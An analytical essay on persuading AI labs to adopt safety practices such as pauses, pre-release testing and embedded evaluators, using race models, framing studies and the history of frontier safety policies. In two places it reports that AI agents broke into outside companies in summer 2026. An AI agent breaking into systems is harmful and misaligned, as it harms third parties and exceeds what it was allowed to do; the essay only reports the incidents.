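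*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other in September 2026. This is weak evidence of a threshold cascade, in which each lab acts once enough others have, because endorsing an idea requires little of a lab and all four had just been through the same alarming summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into at least two outside companies that summer. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that eleven weeks after the endorsements there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

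### When rivals' caution makes racing more attractive

If the cost is 1 plus k, the first firm to adopt gains 1.5 and the second gains 0.5. A third would lose 0.5, so adoption stops at two firms. The cost rises with each adoption because a firm that keeps racing wins more customers, researchers and prestige as its rivals slow down.

Pausing may work like this, depending on what a company's position in the race is worth. If the six firms are level, a firm that pauses falls behind each rival that races, when it could have stayed level, and stays level with each rival that pauses, when it could have got ahead. Either way, it loses one place against each of its five rivals. If every place is worth 1 point, the firm always loses 5 points by pausing, so pausing belongs in the fixed-cost case.

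Finishing places in the race probably aren't all worth the same. If the worst outcome is finishing last, pausing is frightening mainly while rivals are still racing, and a developer gives up less by pausing as more of them join. If most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first, a developer gives up more by pausing as rivals join, and the temptation to keep racing is strongest when all five have stopped.

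Whether adopting pays therefore depends mainly on how much it is worth to be first. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage, but they acknowledge that there may be none, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and act on better information about the market. The closeness of today's race supports their caution, because a lead that disappears in a few months is limited in what it can be worth. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

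But developers increasingly use their models to help build the next ones. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. If this continues, a company could use a small lead to get a bigger one. Delaying one release by a few weeks is probably still a falling-cost practice, but a long halt to training looks more like a rising-cost one.

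*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race with a single prize. Each of n teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses its precautions, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its precautions, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival succeeding, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster).

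Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in precautions raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win. The cut also adds danger, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = μ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1.

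With six teams, a μ of 3 and full enmity, precautions are at 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With only two teams, or with six teams and half the enmity, every team takes complete precautions. (More teams don't always make things worse. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is more likely to be good enough not to cut corners.)

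This race also becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With the same six teams, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, 57% when each team knows only its own, and 60% when everyone knows everyone's. A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a reason to cut corners.

### What a persuader can change

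In the falling-cost case, if a firm's private gain rises from 2.5 to 4.5, it needs one adopting rival instead of three before adopting is worthwhile. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that candidates may name a practice to please Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what attracts recruits. Once every company has the practice, it no longer helps any of them stand out, so this kind of gain is more useful for persuading the second company to adopt than the sixth.

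If a persuader cuts the fixed cost of a practice from 5 to 2, firms don't need to coordinate, because each firm then gains half a point by adopting on its own. Shared tests and ready-made contracts can do this for evaluations. They can't do much for pausing, because the burden there is lost time.

To encourage pausing, it makes more sense to reduce what a company gains by racing. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research aimed at making later models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei wants Congress to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. If rivals also waited, a company that got ahead would find it harder to extend its lead.

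In its 2018 charter, OpenAI tries to reduce the gain from racing in another way. It promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) before OpenAI does. Armstrong and colleagues would call this lower enmity. Since OpenAI decides which projects qualify, its rivals would be unwise to count on the promise.

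A pledge that takes effect only when rivals make it too needs to specify how many companies must sign. Treaties often do this with a minimum-participation clause, which is meant to make signing safe. In the falling-cost case, the right minimum is four. If only three companies sign, none of them is bound, and if four sign, each comes out ahead, so signing is safe. A minimum of three would leave each member half a point worse off, and a minimum of six would let one reluctant company block the pledge for everyone.

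Anthropic's first offer to slow down, in June 2026, applied only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called it "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair criticism of pledges that require every rival to join, but not of conditional pledges in general.

In the rising-cost case, requiring a minimum of six companies can get a pause started, because each company is then choosing between a pause for everyone and a pause for nobody. Once the pause starts, though, each company would gain 3.5 points by secretly racing again. The pause lasts only if the others would find out quickly and go back to racing too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, offers four arrangements: a voluntary pause that relies on public pressure, an agreement among developers to pause under certain conditions, a shared auditor, and a legal duty.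 With the shared auditor, several developers have the same body evaluate their models and agree to pause if any model fails. That seems the best of the voluntary versions, because a company doesn't have to take its rivals' word for the result. Competition law remains an obstacle. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to restrict output.

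**Proof of adoption.** A company has to act on what it believes its rivals will do. Suppose it thinks each of its five rivals has a probability p of really adopting. It then expects 5p adopters, so in the falling-cost case its expected benefit is 5p − 2.5, and it adopts only if p is above one half. If all five sign a pledge but the company gives each only a 40% chance of following through, its expected benefit is −0.5 and it does not adopt.

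Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to two companies, where *p* is the probability that the other company cooperates. If *a* and *b* are a company's payoffs from cooperating when the other does and doesn't, and *c* and *d* are its payoffs from not cooperating, it cooperates when *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. They conclude that trust usually helps, with an exception that covers the rising-cost case. In that case, the expected benefit of adopting is 1.5 − 5*p*, so a firm adopts only if *p* is below 0.3, and greater trust that its rivals will slow down gives it more reason to race. Building trust between chief executives would be the wrong first step for such a practice, unless something also reduces the gain from racing while others slow down.

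Proof is currently hard to get. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The company's share prospectus mentioned an earlier version of the delay, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay was probably real. But a rival deciding whether to wait six weeks as well would want better evidence.

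Armstrong and colleagues' result on information affects what outsiders should check. Rivals benefit from knowing that a company ran its tests and kept its safeguards on, but learning exactly how capable its unreleased model is may just make them rush. An evaluator could confirm the tests and safeguards without publishing the model's capabilities, at least for models that aren't on sale.

### What the model leaves out

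Unlike the six firms, real developers aren't equal. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objected to Amodei's proposed legal rules because big labs can absorb fixed costs and start-ups can't, Axios reports. The same is true of expensive voluntary practices. A minimum number of members also means little if the four that join are the smallest companies. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change dealt with this by requiring 55 countries to join, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. An AI pledge could similarly require its members to account for a minimum share of computing power or revenue.

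Companies also differ in how far ahead they are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, when all capabilities are public, the leading team's precautions depend on its lead over the second, and a team that is far enough ahead can be completely careful. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei has said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company with no lead would have been hurt more by waiting that long.

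The model also assumes the gain is known, although part of it is the value of avoiding accidents that may never happen. One chief executive may estimate the gain at 0.5 and another at 6. A bad accident can raise everyone's estimate at once, and a persuader who was campaigning at the time may wrongly take credit for the change.

Foreign rivals can make an agreement harder to sustain. If a seventh firm abroad never adopts and adds 1 point to everyone's cost, then in the falling-cost case four adopters can no longer sustain an agreement, but five can. If it adds more than 2.5 points, even all six of the other firms can't sustain one. Amodei puts the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, so this added cost matters a lot for long pauses and much less for a two-week test.

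Finally, the people who run these companies care about more than profit. Anthropic announced its six-week delay without requiring rivals to match it. In the falling-cost case, a lone adopter loses 2.5 points, so either Amodei cares about something the model leaves out or the delay hurt Anthropic less than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but the rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

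Askell and colleagues assume companies seek only profit so that they can examine something like a worst case. They don't believe the assumption and warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. They also note that companies that deal with each other repeatedly have more reason to cooperate than those that meet once, because they can build trust and retaliate against cheats. With each new model, AI developers face much the same choice about whether to cooperate.

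## Choosing arguments that fit the audience

The reason a persuader gives a company's leaders for adopting a safety practice is called a frame. The same practice can be a selling point to a sales director, a precaution to a lawyer and a duty to a researcher.

The table takes a single request, that a developer let outsiders test a model before release, and words it for eight frames.

| Frame | How the request might sound | Who is likeliest to listen |
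|---|---|---|
| Customer trust | Banks and hospitals will ask who else has tested this. | Companies that sell to businesses |
| Protection from liability | If this ends in court, you will want an outsider's report. | Lawyers, boards, insurers |
| Readiness for coming law | You will have to do this soon, so learn while mistakes are cheap. | Policy staff, companies that sell in many countries |
| Prestige | Testers only bother with the leading labs. | Newer labs, scientists |
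| Shared reputation | The next accident will hurt all of you, whoever causes it. | Market leaders |
| National advantage | The world will buy from the country whose models it can trust. | Officials, companies that want government contracts |
| Moral duty | You founded this company to make AI safe. | Founders, research staff |
| Keeping the option to slow down | You needn't stop now, but you should be able to. | Worried leaders who won't slow down alone |

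Anyone who argues that a safety practice will earn customers' trust has to show that customers would notice the practice. Customers can see a published test report but not how well a developer guards its model weights, so a company that cares mainly about trust may spend its money on practices customers can see. This argument won't work on a lab that has no customers.

The **liability** argument is that testing makes a developer safer in court, a claim the company's lawyers will check. Testing should often help, given how courts judge negligence. But a test report, like an incident report, can become evidence against the company, so a nervous lawyer may prefer a short test or none. The persuader should be ready to explain who owns the report and who can demand to see it.

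The argument from **readiness for coming law** depends on a roughly correct forecast of what the law will require and when. Such forecasts are difficult in the US. TechCentral reports that Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June 2026, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", meaning no equivalent of the US drug regulator. A company that believed him had little reason to prepare for such a regulator. The argument is more convincing where a government has already passed or announced a law.

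An appeal to **prestige** works only while few companies receive the honour, so the speaker has to be willing to leave some out. It probably won't persuade OpenAI, which doesn't need a tester's recognition to be seen as important.

**Shared reputation** gives every company a good reason to want the others to be careful. It is a weaker reason for a company to be careful alone, because its competitors would benefit without having to take the same precautions, which creates a prisoner's dilemma. The argument therefore suits proposals that cover the whole industry, and a company that uses it has to accept the same checks as everyone else.

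**National advantage** appeals to officials, but it commits the speaker to treating foreign developers as opponents. Someone who has told the White House that testing will help America beat China can't easily ask a Chinese lab to join. It also supports skipping the tests whenever America's lead looks small. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would have been hard that week to persuade an American company to delay a release on patriotic grounds.

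An appeal to **moral duty** invites people to examine the speaker's own conduct. The campaign group PauseAI (2025) wrote to Demis Hassabis, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised openness about testing. Although the accusation comes from campaigners, it would make it awkward for Hassabis to urge a rival to do the right thing.

**Keeping the option to slow down** can be presented as insurance. Suppose the monitoring and procedures needed for a pause cost $10 million, and having them ready would spare the company a $500 million disaster. They pay for themselves once the chance of needing them passes 2%. The speaker has to say what would trigger a pause, or the company may pay for these preparations and never use them. Leaders who oppose any joint slowdown, as Mark Zuckerberg does, may also see the request as the first step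 towards one.

### How Hassabis made his case

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis combined several of these frames to argue for his standards body. His example was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms fund and a federal agency oversees.

Demis Hassabis gave private briefings for months before his essay came out, and by his account they went well. "The noises I've been hearing are very positive," he said of the Trump administration in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). People who hear a plan early can object while the author can still change it, and they don't have to back down in public. The briefings also make it hard to tell what the essay achieved, since some of those who praised it had probably made up their minds before they read it.

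The timing helped too. Anthropic had just been forced to negotiate its way out of the June export controls with no established procedure to follow. Axios reports that OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same situation, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. After that, a published test with a known timetable could look like an improvement. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in the interview but left it out of the essay, perhaps because he was trying to win over the same administration.

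He opens the essay with the benefits of AI and compares artificial general intelligence to the discovery of electricity or fire. When he gets to the risks, he writes that "we are locked in" a commercial and geopolitical race. By saying "we", he includes his own company and avoids asking any rival to accept the blame.

Hassabis's main request is small. Labs would at first share their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Because "up to" sets a maximum, a lab that handed over its model two days before release would comply. Kahn gives the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much bigger request. Hassabis says that once the testing proves "effective and robust", passing it could become a condition of releasing a model in the US. The proposal can therefore appeal to companies that dislike regulation, because it starts as voluntary, and to people who want regulation, because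 it could become mandatory. But he doesn't say who would decide whether the testing is good enough, or by when. According to Kahn, Yoshua Bengio accepted the pragmatic case for starting this way but called for a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

The exemption for start-ups is narrower than news reports suggested. Hassabis exempts "any non-frontier models, say from startups or academia", so a start-up whose model met the benchmarks would face the same tests as Google. The wording still addresses the complaint that safety rules burden small labs most, and Google gives up nothing by offering it.

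Hassabis's appeal to prestige would reward labs for building more powerful models. He told Axios that being tested shows that a lab matters, which is "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". But under his plan, a company would become a "Frontier Lab" by scoring well on capability benchmarks, whether or not its model then proved safe. It would be better to give the title to labs that pass the safety tests.

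The most demanding idea in Hassabis's essay takes up half a sentence. If the situation became serious enough, the standards body he proposed could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs "if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide. In July, a reader who wanted no slowdown could treat this as a remote possibility. When Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace in September, he posted that it was "also why" he had proposed a standards body, as ETV Bharat shows. Because the essay already included the option to slow down, he could emphasize it once his audience wanted it.

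Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had welcomed the plan. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he wanted to avoid "any one model drop that breaks the world", which comes close to the shared-reputation frame. Elon Musk of xAI called the plan "a good starting point for discussions", although in June he had responded to the push for an AI regulator by suggesting the name "AIAIAI", TechCentral reports. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the plan "thoughtful". According to Kahn, even Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology companies, thought it was better than direct government regulation of frontier AI.

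None of these remarks included a promise to submit a model, so they don't count as uptake. But the essay did prompt the talks between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about a standards body, according to CNN reporting cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

The comparison with FINRA probably made the proposal more persuasive. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it with the models that two other lab leaders chose that summer. Amodei wanted an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power from the first day to block a release, and Altman wanted an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The White House had ruled out an FDA for AI but could still consider a FINRA, especially since the labs would pay for it. But anyone who uses the comparison also has to defend FINRA's record. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has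 repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of small investors.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) states its ambition as "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", where adoption means businesses and the public using AI. This wording suits governments that want their economies to benefit from AI and companies that want to sell it, whereas Hassabis was writing for developers who are racing each other. Almost nobody opposes safe adoption, so the phrase is easy to endorse, but it does little to help persuade a developer to delay a product.

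### Experiments on messages to organisations

The effect of Hassabis's wording on AI labs is unknown because no experiment compared his essay with a different one. Researchers have, however, measured the effect of wording on other organisations.

Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, studied employees who tried to interest their managers in social issues such as poverty or the environment. They counted an attempt as successful if the manager gave the issue time, money or attention. The American Psychological Association's *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019) describes the four parts of the research. In one, a survey of 141 working adults, those who had tried this reported most success when they had made a moral argument and tied it to the organisation's values. Another compared the arguments employees said they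 had used with the responses their managers reported, across 88 employee-manager pairs. Moral language that fitted the company's mission again did best, ahead of business language and of moral language that didn't fit. A study of 305 more pairs also found that moral language worked better when it fitted the mission.

The fourth part, an experiment, had the opposite result. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine supervising staff at a manufacturing company where an employee suggests a green technology. Participants found the business argument more persuasive than the moral one. Mayer suspects they answered according to how they think managers ought to decide, which is possible. But the surveys also have a weakness, because the employees chose their own words. Those with sympathetic bosses may have felt freer to talk about right and wrong, and might have succeeded with any argument.

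The proposed explanation for the survey results is that managers expect to feel guilty if they refuse, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Mayer works. Guilt seems more likely when the request comes from a colleague than from a rival chief executive. So the research is most useful to a developer's own staff, though even for them the evidence that moral language causes success is fairly weak. The research does suggest quoting the company's stated values where possible. An OpenAI researcher can point to the company's charter. Someone at Meta could argue that a wider choice of outside evaluators serves Zuckerberg's stated aim of keeping power out of a few hands.

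Security warnings provide better evidence, because researchers can randomly assign recipients different messages and then check who acts. They scan the internet for badly configured systems, write to the people responsible, and scan again to see which have been fixed.

In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) compared ways to warn thousands of network operators about three kinds of security problem. They wrote to some operators directly. For others, they contacted the national computer emergency team or asked the US team to pass the warning on. For one firewall problem, 9.8% of operators had fixed at least something two days after a direct, detailed message, compared with 3.1% when the warning went through the national teams and 1.4% when it went through the US team, which may never have forwarded the warnings.

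Detailed messages, which explained the problem and how to fix it, did better at first than short ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Sending a second message to operators who had ignored the first had no effect. Even the most successful approach got no more than 18% of operators to act.

The messages had no significant effect on machines that attackers can use to flood other people's networks. Li and colleagues suspected that earlier warnings had already reached the operators who were willing to listen. But this was also the only one of the three problems that mainly harmed strangers, as many AI risks do.

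Reaching someone can be the hardest part of persuading them. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign in which only 2,064 of 35,832 warnings got through, but about 40% of the warnings that website owners read led to a repair. This obstacle is smaller with AI developers because their leaders are easy to identify, but a good argument could still go to someone who can't act on it.

The evidence on whether framing matters is mixed. *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared a message about harm to a website's users with a more technical one and found no significant difference in repairs. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (Maass, Stöver and colleagues, 2020) found a large difference between frames. The researchers wrote to the owners of German websites that used Google Analytics without shortening visitors' internet addresses, which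 broke data protection law. The messages came by letter or email from a private citizen, a computer science group or a law group, and described the problem as a threat to privacy, a breach of the law, or a breach that could bring a fine.

Of the sites sent a letter from the law group about compliance, 76.3% were fixed, compared with 33.9% of those sent an email from the computer scientists about privacy and 9.2% of the control group, which received no message. The two messages differed in sender, medium and framing, so the gap between them can't all be attributed to framing. By mistake, every reminder letter from the law group also mentioned the fine, whatever the first letter had said. Maass and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the legal framing can increase repairs.

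These owners already had a legal duty, so the result supports using legal arguments with AI developers only where a law exists or is close to passing. It also suggests choosing the argument and the messenger together, because a letter about legal risk is more worrying when it comes from lawyers.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021), a trial with 1,359 German website operators, tested a more alarming message that described the danger more fully. The fuller description didn't help in emails and reduced repairs after some letters. Overall, 48.9% of the operators who received a warning fixed the problem within a month, compared with 4.3% of those who didn't receive one. Repair rates were up to 25 percentage points higher for letters than for emails.

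None of these trials involved an AI developer, and correcting a website setting is much easier than delaying a model. A trial on AI developers would also be unlikely to produce a clear answer, because it would include few labs and they would probably compare the letters they received. Suppose researchers sent a business argument to six labs and a moral one to another six, and five labs in one group adopted the practice but only one in the other. With six adopters among twelve labs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

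### When the argument gets in the way

Business arguments may persuade companies to adopt only the safety measures that are profitable. A company that accepts outside testing because customers like it has a reason to drop the testing when customers stop caring, and no business case will persuade it to give up a year's revenue. This objection seems right for long pauses, but it is weaker for testing and incident reporting, which cost much less. A practice can also outlast the reason for it. Outside testers hired to reassure banks may find a danger that the banks never asked about, and the company then has to decide how to respond.

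A persuader can also make a moral argument to people who hold moral views, while keeping the business argument for the finance department. The two arguments conflict only if the persuader promises that safety will always be profitable. That promise is false, and a company that discovers this will trust the persuader's next request less.

Alarming language can also look self-interested. When the head of an AI company warns that AI could be catastrophic, he advertises how powerful his product is, and he may then propose rules that his company would help to write. The technology analyst Carmi Levy called Hassabis's plan a "self-serving roadmap", according to Kahn. In TechCentral's report, Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US communications regulator, warned that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems while giving governments cover".

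Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models that no government controls could have dangerous cyber capabilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones. Critics can object that this warning suits Google's commercial interests, since Google sells access to closed models. He also stressed that the large labs' own future models would be dangerous, which is more believable because it suits those interests less.

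A warning can benefit the speaker and still be true. To make its warning more believable, a company can make a sacrifice before asking others to make it, or let someone with no commercial interest deliver the message. Specific examples also help. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have dates, victims and known causes, so a persuader can describe one, explain which test would have caught it, and ask the developer to run that test.

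## Going first and asking rivals to match

Once one company has adopted a safety practice, its rivals can see whether the practice is workable and roughly what it costs.

To use this deliberately, a company adopts the practice, publishes the details so that others can copy them, and makes it easy to see when a rival refuses. Publishing the details saves a rival work, since its lawyers can start from an existing policy or contract. Refusals are easier to see when the first company describes the practice precisely. Nobody can show that a rival has refused to "take safety seriously", but a journalist can ask whether it has published a safety policy or let an outside evaluator work on site.

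Anthropic has tried this twice on a large scale, with frontier safety policies in 2023 and embedded evaluators in 2026.

### How frontier safety policies spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It included a promise to pause if the company's safeguards weren't ready. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published a general description of what such a policy should contain.

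OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to ZDNET's *OpenAI shares safety updates after whistleblower complaints, lawmaker demands*. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. METR compared three such policies in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. It had not published a newer count by November 2026.

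The December comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, found nine elements that recur.

| Element | Policies with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
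| Testing that tries to bring out full capabilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Set times for testing | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Internal and external oversight | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

Half of the companies had all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had four. Its policy also deals with different dangers, such as malware and discriminatory decisions, so counting twelve companies somewhat overstates how far Anthropic's idea spread. Two of the elements that every company included, oversight and updating, require fairly little. For example, a company can satisfy METR's definition of oversight by stating an intention.

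### Whether Anthropic caused the rest

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it counted the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks among the original policy's successes. Those frameworks did come after the original policy, but other factors could also explain them. Governments were asking for similar things at the time, and the companies shared advisers and worried about the same risks.

OpenAI's explanation at the time emphasised governments. In an update before Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, OpenAI presented its coming policy alongside its progress on its July commitments to the White House. It also described a safety board it ran with Microsoft that had already reviewed GPT-4. OpenAI therefore had a procedure for blocking a dangerous release before Anthropic published anything.

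The same update shows that OpenAI was paying attention to the new format. OpenAI compared the joint board with "responsible scaling policies", a phrase that Anthropic and METR had introduced only weeks earlier. It also acknowledged that the board covered releases but not earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model. The framework that OpenAI published in December did cover development. This sequence is the best evidence that Anthropic changed what a rival did, though it is circumstantial.

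The two companies' lists of dangers also grew more alike. In February 2024 OpenAI's framework tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy, according to OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024). By December 2025 it tracked biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Anthropic's list was almost the same.

Shared risks can explain some of this. Any developer whose model has extensive knowledge of biology will think about biological weapons. But shared risks explain the similar wording less well. Anthropic's weapons threshold refers to helping people with "basic technical backgrounds", OpenAI's refers to novices with "a basic relevant technical background", and one of Microsoft's refers to a medium-skilled person with, for example, a science education. Either at least one developer read another's policy, or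 they all used the same adviser's notes.

METR was the obvious adviser because it had introduced the concept, and Anthropic was arguably the first company to adopt it. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders had previously worked at OpenAI, so the two companies also had personal ties. These policies might still have emerged without Anthropic, but METR would have had a harder time persuading companies to adopt a format that none had tried.

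For the later adopters, the case for governments is much stronger. All twelve companies in METR's comparison had signed the Seoul commitments. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 could have copied Anthropic at any time from September 2023, and they waited about seventeen months, until a summit in Paris gave them a deadline. (Companies that sign things in Seoul may also be the ones that would have written a policy anyway, so the overlap doesn't prove that the summit caused it.)

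Anthropic probably sped up OpenAI's policy by some months and influenced what it covered. Its larger effect came through governments, which could ask other companies for a kind of document that already existed. If this is right, a company that goes first should focus less on impressing its rivals and more on writing a policy that an official could turn into a one-page request.

### Version 3.0 and the dropped pledge

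Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell short. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to hold back. In place of the old promise, it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

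Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up more dangerous. The thresholds had also proved hard to apply because tests of a model's risk were often inconclusive, particularly in biology. Governments had also acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, argued that binding rules written years in advance are likely to be wrong.

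Critics read the change as a broken promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The text had always allowed Anthropic to revise it, but some senior staff dismissed people who said in public that the commitment to pause was unclear. Meanwhile, Anthropic gained recruits and goodwill from people who believed the policy was binding. Habryka agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision.

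A developer that goes first asks rivals to rely on its word, so it seems fair to hold it to the impression it gave, even if the fine print was narrower.

On paper, most rivals had matched the commitment to pause. But in 2025 OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The previous version of Anthropic's policy had a similar exception, for cases where the extra risk from Anthropic would be small. Each promise to pause therefore depended on the others keeping theirs, and no company could check whether they would.

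Anthropic made an almost unconditional promise, although it was willing to adopt the safety practices only if rivals did too. It would have done better in 2023 to name the rivals whose agreement it needed. A conditional promise would have earned it less praise, but OpenAI and Google would have known what they could get by signing up, and Anthropic would have had much less to retract.

Anthropic still paused after dropping the promise, with a six-week training delay in November 2026, but dropping it made pauses harder to predict. A rival deciding whether to slow down wants to know what Anthropic will do next spring, and version 3.0 provides little information about that.

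The replacement policy lets outsiders see more of Anthropic's reasoning, but its promise is less clear than the old one. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that a survey about how people used the model provided little evidence of the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the way it framed the questions. Anthropic is not obliged to stop anything when an expert rejects its reasoning in this way.

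### Anthropic's second attempt: embedded evaluators

Less than seven months after version 3.0, Amodei again asked rivals to match him. His essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators, which needed no other company's agreement. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too.

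Amodei chose a sensible practice. Embedding evaluators is far less of a burden on a company than a pause, and it is fairly easy to see whether a company has done it. It also addresses the problem that made the earlier pledge fail, because an evaluator inside a company can check whether it follows its own policy. Rubio-Licht reported that Amodei's essay called for evaluators to have "employee-like access" and "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments".

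Evaluators tried to define the practice before the companies could. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, and have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Three days later, GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

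Anthropic's first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, did not obviously meet those conditions. Anthropic announced the partnership on the day of the letter, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses adopt Anthropic's products, and NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* noted that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

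The second partner, METR, was better. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

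Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. The architecture is off limits because evaluators may also work for other developers. For a similar reason, METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see the embedded team's work.

These terms took some bargaining. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. Anthropic had more reason than most to compromise, since it had started the effort and a weak first contract would have set a low standard for everyone else.

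Anthropic's actions are also easy to overstate. Employee-like access applies to METR, which is on the top of three tiers. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage and more limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical chapter of Anthropic's risk report, is on the bottom tier, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

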